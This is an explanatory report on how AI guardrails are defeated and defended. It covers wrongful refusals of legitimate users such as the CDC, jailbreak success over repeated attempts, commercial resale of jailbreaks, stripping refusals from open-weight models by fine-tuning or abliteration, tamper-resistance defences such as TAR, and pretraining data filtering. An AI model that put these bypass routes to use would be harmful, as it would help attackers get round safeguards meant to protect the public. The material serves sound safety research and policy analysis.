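How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend on the subject. Davies describes a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Reports about jailbreaks often seem to conflict partly because a company can truthfully report strong protection against biological weapons while users post screenshots of the same model saying something vile.

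The difference is partly due to where developers choose to focus their effort. Biological weapons could kill very large numbers of people, so companies have built classifiers specifically for them. A classifier trained to detect help with pathogens won't necessarily detect a fraud scheme.

Dangerous biology requests are also easier to block without annoying customers. AISI points out that a developer can block a subject more strictly if few people have a good reason to ask about it. Few users need detailed instructions for making a virus more dangerous, and those who do usually work for institutions that can identify themselves. By contrast, a request to find a software flaw could come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it, and both may use the same words.

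Protection is uneven even within biology, and biology isn't always the best-protected field. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious biology requests without a jailbreak. In November 2026 tests by Gray Swan, a company that measures how people could misuse AI, three of the newest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were slightly easier to break on biological weapons than on chemical ones.

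### The price of strictness

Developers have to count the harmless requests that a guardrail refuses as well as the harmful ones it lets through. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifiers caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system. If these figures are typical, the best classifiers have become better at stopping attackers while refusing fewer harmless requests.

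An average over all traffic can hide who is wrongly refused, though. Most people never ask about pathogens or malware, so the wrong refusals fall mainly on people who work with them. Constantin's article on the Cisco test mentions that the CDC, the US public health agency, was among those blocked. A security team checking whether a flaw in its own network is exploitable has a similar problem, because the classifier's input doesn't include the sender's job.

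To build its test, FAR.AI needed AI models to rate whether its dangerous requests were realistic and clearly harmful. Closed models often refused, so it used open-weight ones. It also used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the requests. Strict guardrails had led safety researchers to use models with weaker guardrails, and other defenders may well do the same.

Providers can reduce this problem by registering trusted organisations, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their most capable hacking models. A provider can then relax the rules for a hospital laboratory or a security company while keeping them strict for anonymous users. But the provider needs staff to check applications, small organisations may find it hard to qualify, and a criminal who takes over a trusted account also gets the relaxed rules.

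Few guardrail tests measure both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December that gives models harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects and combines the results into a single score, with more weight on refusing the harmful ones. The test's first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scores easier to defend but leaves out many requests that developers find difficult to decide on.

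### What happens after 50 attempts?

A guardrail that stops 98 or 99 attacks out of 100 is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that one attempt, whether a single message or a longer conversation, gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

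Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets past the guardrails is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates.

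| Model and subject | One attempt | Five attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 14% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 27% | 96% |

Someone could make 50 attempts in an afternoon. If the attempts were independent, even a fourfold difference in the success rate per attempt would do little more than delay a patient attacker.

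Real attempts are not independent, because a guardrail that detects an attack once will probably detect it again. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1.4% of possible attacks always work and the rest never do. An attacker who tries one attack 50 times still has a 1.4% chance of success, while one who tries 50 unrelated attacks has a 51% chance. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends more on how many different attacks they try than on how many messages they send.

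Gray Swan's public contests suggest that success depends heavily on who is attacking. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, more than 1,200, and each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once.

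Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain some of the difference. But the numbers are also consistent with skill varying a lot and people reusing attacks that work. The table therefore probably overstates the danger from a typical novice, and it may understate the danger from a skilled attacker, who uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

### Bans, reuse and repairs

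The provider can learn from failures too, and can ban an attacker long before the fiftieth attempt. Suppose a provider bans each account after five attempts. If we still assume that attempts are independent, an attacker with one account has about a 7% chance of getting a forbidden answer on chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. Making 50 attempts would take 10 accounts. That is a minor inconvenience if anyone can open an account with a new email address, but a serious obstacle if every account requires a different verified identity.

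Each success in the table is one forbidden reply. An attacker who needs dozens, and has no universal jailbreak, has to make more failed attempts to get each new one, and the provider can see those attempts. This is why AISI and FAR.AI concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker go through the failed attempts only once.

Published estimates of the cost of an attack mostly leave out account bans. FAR.AI's figure of under $300 is for API credits, so an attacker who also had to replace banned accounts would pay more. But someone banned by one company can still open an account with another, and an attacker who fails against Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5. As long as a weakly protected model is capable enough for the task, stronger guardrails on other models do little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch.

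Someone who finds a jailbreak can also pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of a tool like this need only the money to buy it. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and sells it to 100 people, that is about four minutes of expert time per buyer.

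The provider can limit this trade by fixing jailbreaks quickly, since customers won't keep paying for a tool that has stopped working. But the provider has to find out about the jailbreak and then act on it. The 15-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been public since the company's previous model.

Even companies with strong guardrails may be slow to respond to reported jailbreaks. In July, a security researcher and collaborators at a US software security institute described several ways around Anthropic's protections. In December 2026, the researcher complained that a jailbreak of the company's chatbots still worked and said that Anthropic had not answered emails about it, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how much dangerous help someone could get by using the jailbreak.

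## Why can anyone who downloads a model remove its guardrails?

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its guardrails because they control both the software that runs the model and the weights that make it refuse. One change to the weights can permanently remove most refusals, and the developer cannot reverse it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can stop a jailbreak by fixing the weakness it exploits.

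The filters around a hosted model are the easiest guardrails to avoid, because a downloaded model can run without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that rules about who may use the model also fail, because open weights are by definition available to everyone. The only guardrails left are those inside the weights, which for most open models means refusal training.

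### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses the knowledge it gained in pretraining. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals from Meta's Llama models, the models scored about the same as before on a test of hazardous biology, because they already had the knowledge.

Refusal training is surprisingly easy to undo. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the AI researcher Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Without that part, models became much more willing to answer.

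People remove refusals in two main ways. One is to fine-tune the model on forbidden requests paired with full answers. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 such examples. The other, often called "abliteration", is to edit the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that leads to a refusal. This takes less computing power because it involves no training.

Sometimes people weaken a model's guardrails by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless material, such as its own customer service records, may find that the model refuses harmful requests less often. If the company then publishes its version, other people can download the weakened model.

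Some models have no refusals to remove, because developers often publish the pretrained model as well as the finished assistant. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes an assistant built on an unmoderated pretrained model. Its makers trained it on data from which the safety-related content had been deliberately removed.

The developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. It also cannot see how people use those copies, because they work without an internet connection, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains.

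### Can any open model withstand tampering?

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights each. Every model failed, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Six fine-tuned it on harmful material. Two fine-tuned it on harmless material, to imitate a well-meaning developer. The last interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights.

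An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. To measure usefulness, the researchers gave the model 560 questions from a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tried 40 settings for each method of tampering with each model, discarded any that lowered the usefulness score by more than a tenth, and reported the most harmful result among the rest.

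The limit on lost usefulness matters because it is easy to make a model agree to harmful requests by badly damaging its abilities. When the researchers dropped the limit, one kind of tampering cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to help with a weapon, but its help probably wouldn't be very useful.

Even with the limit, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on all 21 models. Among models of 7 to 8 billion weights with no special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective kind of tampering averaged 0.84 across the models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from knowing more sophisticated methods.

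The differences between ordinary models were small. In the Qwen3 family, finished assistants resisted tampering slightly better than the pretrained models they came from. The assistant with 4 billion weights averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its pretrained version, where lower is better. Llama assistants scored worse than their pretrained versions, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests, though they refused about as often after tampering.

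Of the five models with built-in defences, the one trained with a method called TAR did best against the worst attack, lowering the top score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, it answered only about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, kept the model useful and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but made no difference against malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

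These results are strong evidence about refusals in small models, and thinner evidence on larger models points the same way. After malicious fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-weight relatives under the same kind of attack. The benchmark is also limited because its grader rewards convincing answers, which may be incorrect, and because the researchers did not test models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

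### Larger models have more to give away

The knowledge in a tampered model limits how dangerous it can be. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the jailbreak price estimates, studied this in July 2025 by comparing models of different sizes, from 1 to 405 billion weights for Llama and from 0.5 to 72 billion for Qwen.

They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answered by its accuracy on a test of related knowledge. The 1,111 requests were about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The test had nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, which are harmless enough to publish. The safety gap is the difference between a model's result without safeguards and its result with them.

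In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones answered up to 95%. The table applies these figures to the smallest and largest models, assuming both go from answering 5% of requests to 95%.

| | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
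| Accuracy on the biology questions | 55% | 85% |
| Result with safeguards (accuracy × 5%) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Result without safeguards (accuracy × 95%) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The table probably understates how much the gap grows. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. If we correct for guessing, the small model could answer about 40% of the questions and the large one about 80%, so the large model contained about twice as much dangerous knowledge that could be released.

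The top half of the table also shows why testing a model with its safeguards on can mislead. The two models look almost equally safe, so a developer could conclude that making its models larger had added no danger. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the published safety tests for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models appeared to cover only versions with intact safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests.

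The method is rough because answering harmless biology questions is different from guiding someone through making a weapon, and a model might do worse on the dangerous questions than on their harmless substitutes. The study also covered only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards.

Newer models have more dangerous knowledge, but it is less clear whether their refusals are still as easy to remove. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model. Stokel-Walker reports that the model wrote working exploits for known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers removed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with the company that makes GLM-5.3, but the result is consistent with independent researchers' findings on older models.

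*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) found more mixed results. The study applied automated editing to recent models from four families and to their predecessors, then gave each altered model 972 harmful requests. With one editing method, the older OLMo model refused only 3.6% of the requests, while the newer one refused 65%. Newer Qwen models also kept more of their refusals. But with another method, Google's older Gemma model refused 26.6% of the requests, while the newer one refused only 0.6%.

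Only five of the study's 16 comparisons showed a change larger than the normal variation between runs, and in four of those five the newer model was more resistant. This is mildly encouraging, but attackers can choose both their method and their model. If one method works poorly on a new OLMo model, they can try fine-tuning it or download Gemma instead.

### Closed, open and altered models on the same test

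Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British non-profit, tested all three kinds of model on the same questions for a benchmark it launched at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. In the pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were versions that other people had stripped of their guardrails and posted online.

Each request was for help with some form of terrorist activity, made in a single message with no jailbreak. The group worded the requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question. To see whether the model added anything, it also compared the answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar amount of time.

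The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across the whole sample, models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of responses gave meaningful help beyond what a search would return. In another 15% of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same.

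Among models with their guardrails intact, whether a model was open or closed mattered less than one might expect. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind. Developers can evidently train an open model to refuse direct requests for harmful help as well as a closed one does, but only the developer of a closed model can keep those refusals in place.

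The pilot tested only two stripped models, too few to generalize about altered models, and four closed models, too few to compare companies. The requests covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the group has identified. Because the testers never followed up on their first message, the intact models probably appeared safer than they would with a persistent user.

A larger round of tests followed in October, with more than 130 AI systems and hundreds of prompts. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that about 60% of the systems failed. The clearest result for this question comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 after someone removed its refusals, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle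 ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026).

### Most users can skip the tampering

Removing guardrails used to take time and expertise. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that it once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

In May 2026, Alice and the Financial Times used a free automated tool to remove the guardrails from models including Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. This took under ten minutes on a standard laptop, according to a summary by the law firm Akerman. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that the altered models responded to requests about creating a biological weapon, writing malware to steal credit card data and writing stories about child sexual abuse.

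The demonstration shows that the models would answer, but not how good their answers were. The laptop figure probably applies only to smaller models. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Alice sells security services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the academic studies support its main point.

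Most people who want an altered model don't even need this tool, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered with it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels for models without guardrails. The creator of the tool in the Financial Times test says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

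These numbers don't directly show how many people use altered models. Many of the listings are probably the same altered model in different file formats, and one person or an automated system can download a model many times. Uploaders also choose the labels themselves, so a label doesn't guarantee that a model works as advertised. Still, thousands of altered models are listed, and an attacker needs only one that is good enough for the job.

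Altered versions of large, recent models are now available. Stokel-Walker found a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. In September, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, launched a model based on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo. If a company ran an altered model on its own servers, its customers would not need to buy the hardware. But the company could see customers' requests and ban customers, so they would lose some of the privacy that makes downloaded models attractive to criminals.

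Models with their guardrails already removed mainly help novices. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the guardrails themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is a different matter.

Some people have legitimate reasons to want such a model. Security researchers need help with attacks to defend against them, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. Weidmann also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. This is a real argument for letting people alter models, but allowing it means accepting that some of those people will be criminals, because anyone can download the same file.

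### What an altered model loses

Tampering can make a model worse at everything, but the loss is often small. Dombrowski and colleagues asked an AI judge to rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The models they fine-tuned typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. The loss was smaller for larger models, the ones a serious attacker would want. Models whose weights they edited answered about as well as before.

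Fine-tuning barely changed the models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests, so those tests would not have revealed the damage it did. A model can still pick the right option while writing worse explanations. This makes it hard to say how much an attacker loses, because someone planning a complicated crime needs long written answers far more than multiple-choice ones.

Editing out a model's refusals also has side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and edited models from two families on decisions unrelated to forbidden topics. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Yet the edited models in both families became more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other.

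A model that sounds more certain than it should could mislead an attacker who cannot check its answers. But these changes in tone and judgement are modest and unlikely to deter anyone who wants a model that never refuses.

### What tampering does not supply

Removing the guardrails only gives an attacker access to the information already in the model, and doesn't correct the model's mistakes. Even the largest Llama model in the Safety Gap study got about 15% of the biology questions wrong, and a novice would have no way of knowing which ones. An expert, who needs the model less, could spot many of the errors.

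Removing a model's guardrails doesn't supply the computing power to run it. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. GLM-5.2, at 1.51 terabytes, would still take up about 380 gigabytes if compressed to a quarter of its size. Dombrowski and colleagues used eight high-end data centre chips, and even these could not run their standard removal process on the largest Llama model. A criminal group could rent such machines, but a teenager with a laptop will usually have to settle for a smaller model that contains less knowledge.

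To make a physical weapon, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model can describe a laboratory procedure, but removing its guardrails does not supply any of these.

Other kinds of misuse need much less. A fraudster who wants a script for scam calls already has a phone, and a criminal who wants malware already has a computer. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told Michigan Public that he worries more about the encouragement models give than the information. Some altered models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence, and even a small model on a cheap laptop can do this.

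## Can a downloadable model keep its guardrails?

As far as anyone knows, a downloadable model can't keep its guardrails permanently. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make this slow and expensive. The best method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In published tests, attacking even this safeguard has cost less than $100 of computing time, provided that the attacker already had the missing material.

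Researchers have tried two strategies. One is to train a model so that later fine-tuning does not restore the forbidden help. The other is to filter the training data.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary refusal training doesn't account for how a model would behave after someone fine-tuned it. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. In the comparison of 21 open models, TAR produced the most resistant of the specially defended Llama models.

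At each step of TAR, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would. It then measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers and adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful copy.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the objective in symbols. In slightly simplified form, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

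E[H(a(θ))] + λ × R(θ)

Here a is a simulated attack, drawn at random from a set the developer has prepared, and a(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. H measures how strongly the attacked model favors a harmful answer over a refusal, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R measures damage to the model's ordinary usefulness. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or if its internal activity on that text drifts from the original model's. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much this damage counts.

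Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. Version A refuses almost everything as released, but its H is 0.9 after an attack. Version B has an H of only 0.3 after the same attack, but it is a little less useful, with an R of 0.2 compared with 0.1 for A. If λ is 1, A scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the training favours B, which has the lower score. If λ is 10, A scores 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 and B scores 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3, so the training favours A, even though it is easier to tamper with.

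A later method, SEAM, tries to train the model so that weight changes that improve its harmful answers also make it worse at everything else. Someone who fine-tuned the model on harmful examples would end up with one that is willing to help but no longer very capable.

### How these defences did in later tests

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the same defences do much worse when other people attack them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no defence added after pretraining that had withstood more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning in tests by outsiders. A step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. Defences that lasted longer tended to badly damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in the 21-model comparison.

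Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that simple attacks without fine-tuning often got harmful answers from models protected by TAR or SEAM.

One likely reason for these failures is that the training objective minimises the average harm over attacks the developer thought to simulate, while a real attacker can try many attacks and keep the one that works best. Casper and colleagues point out that each of these methods trains against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a wider variety might help. But simulating attacks takes a lot of compute, because the training has to repeat them at every step. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, they used 750 rounds of training with simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps each, whereas an attacker can easily run hundreds of steps.

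The other likely reason is that the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. These methods are meant to make it hard to reach, but an attacker needs to find only one way to reach it that the developer overlooked.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of data filtering on a language model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, varying only what they removed from the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

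The filter had two stages. The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the remaining documents were about the dangerous subjects. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

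The researchers tried a strict version of the filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. A milder version used the classifier to keep harmless documents that had been flagged, but only in the last phase of training.

The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one, and with unfiltered models that they had protected after pretraining using circuit breaking. This method trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes a dangerous subject. They chose it because it had resisted tampering best in earlier tests. They left out TAR, another protection method, because it needed a lot of computing power, was hard to run reliably and had done poorly when others tested it.

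To measure dangerous knowledge, *Deep Ignorance* used a multiple-choice test like the one in the Safety Gap study. The researchers found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version, in which they never showed the model the options together and measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

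On the second version, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered the score slightly more. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Anthropic got a similar but weaker result the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering out information on weapons of mass destruction cut a model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, measured relative to random guessing.

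The larger difference appeared when the researchers tampered with the models. They fine-tuned each one on the 24,453 documents, twice through, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly wore away circuit breaking but brought back none of the filtered knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own customers is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

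The researchers also trained the models on false information about biological threats, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This did not work, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the language of biology and so better at guessing.

### Putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps isn't many for someone with the right computer. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the study's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in rented computing time.

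*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which is also about where its attacks stopped. Maiwald and colleagues instead describe 10,000 steps as the most fine-tuning it took to recover the lost performance. Either way, the attack costs little, and running it for twice as long would add only another $50.

The data may be a bigger obstacle. The documents used in the attack and the accompanying test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, and that truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. That would stop most novices, but the work only has to be done once, because whoever does it can post the new weights online.

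An attacker can also skip fine-tuning and put the missing information in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary with each question, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Circuit breaking worked better against this attack because it made models worse at using dangerous information even when the prompt contained it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. However, no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

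How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. Someone who already has a paper can read it without a model's help. But a novice may not understand the paper or know which one to look for, and a model with a search tool could help with both. Experts are better than novices at finding technical answers on the web, so a model that has never learned a subject may also be worse at searching for it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

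These models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained for chat. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, which would make filtering harder. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Filtering in protein models

In October 2026, researchers from AISI, Oxford and the non-profit SecureBio published a similar test on a different kind of model, a protein language model. These models learn by predicting hidden parts of the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein and to design new proteins, but someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some already rely on filtering the training data. The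 training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a popular open model. They removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

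Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. It also had a larger effect on larger models. To test how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, the researchers compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory results, where a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The table shows how much this score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

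| Proteins | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with all viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only about a third as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. Studies of text models with up to 5 billion weights have found the same trend, which eases the worry that filtering will stop working as models get larger.

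The effect varied widely between viruses, though. Removing the data mostly hurt the models' performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models handled that family best. It made almost no difference to mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, a model with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data centre chip and cost $47 to $79. The same recovery cost about $15 for a model with 650 million weights and $1 to $2 for one with 150 million. As a rough extrapolation, if the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a student more than a criminal group.

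AISI describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, about a separate study, reported that dangerous knowledge in biological models either came back with minimal effort or had never fully disappeared.

### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as a success, while the protein study presents it as a safeguard that modest resources can defeat. Their measurements differ less than these conclusions suggest.

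| | *Deep Ignorance* | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text | Protein sequences |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
| Fine-tuning data | 24,453 documents on the filtered subject | The removed sequences themselves |
| Length of fine-tuning | 305 million tokens | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
| Computing cost | About $50 | Up to $79 |

Much of the disagreement is about what filtering should be compared with. *Deep Ignorance* compares it with defences added after pretraining, which fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues compare it with what an attacker can afford. Filtering can be far better than the alternatives and still be cheap to undo. The largest protein models withstood more fine-tuning than the text models in *Deep Ignorance*, although a token of text and a single amino acid are hardly equivalent.

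The attacks also used different material. In the protein study, the researchers trained the model on the missing sequences and then tested it on similar ones. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used well under 1% of the text the filter had removed, which came to about 40 billion tokens if the removed documents were of average length. An attacker with more of the missing text might have done better.

This difference arises partly because viral sequences are in public databases, in a standard format that a model can learn from immediately. Information about weapons is scattered across papers and mixed with errors, and some of it is not public. So filtering should keep working longer where the removed data are hard to collect. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous biological data or to the models, although keeping a model private helps less if others can rebuild it from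 its published description.

The kind of ability may matter too. A text model can't work out the result of a particular experiment from encyclopedia articles, but a protein model may be able to apply what it learns from one protein to another, because all proteins obey the same chemistry. When the researchers gave a filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it regained between a third and two-thirds of its lost ability to predict viral mutations, depending on the test. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless fine-tuning restored none of the lost ability.

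### Can a developer filter out hacking?

If related skills can partly replace missing data, filtering should work poorly against hacking, which uses much the same skills as ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI still tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. The Reuters report *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

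Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, and measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
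| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

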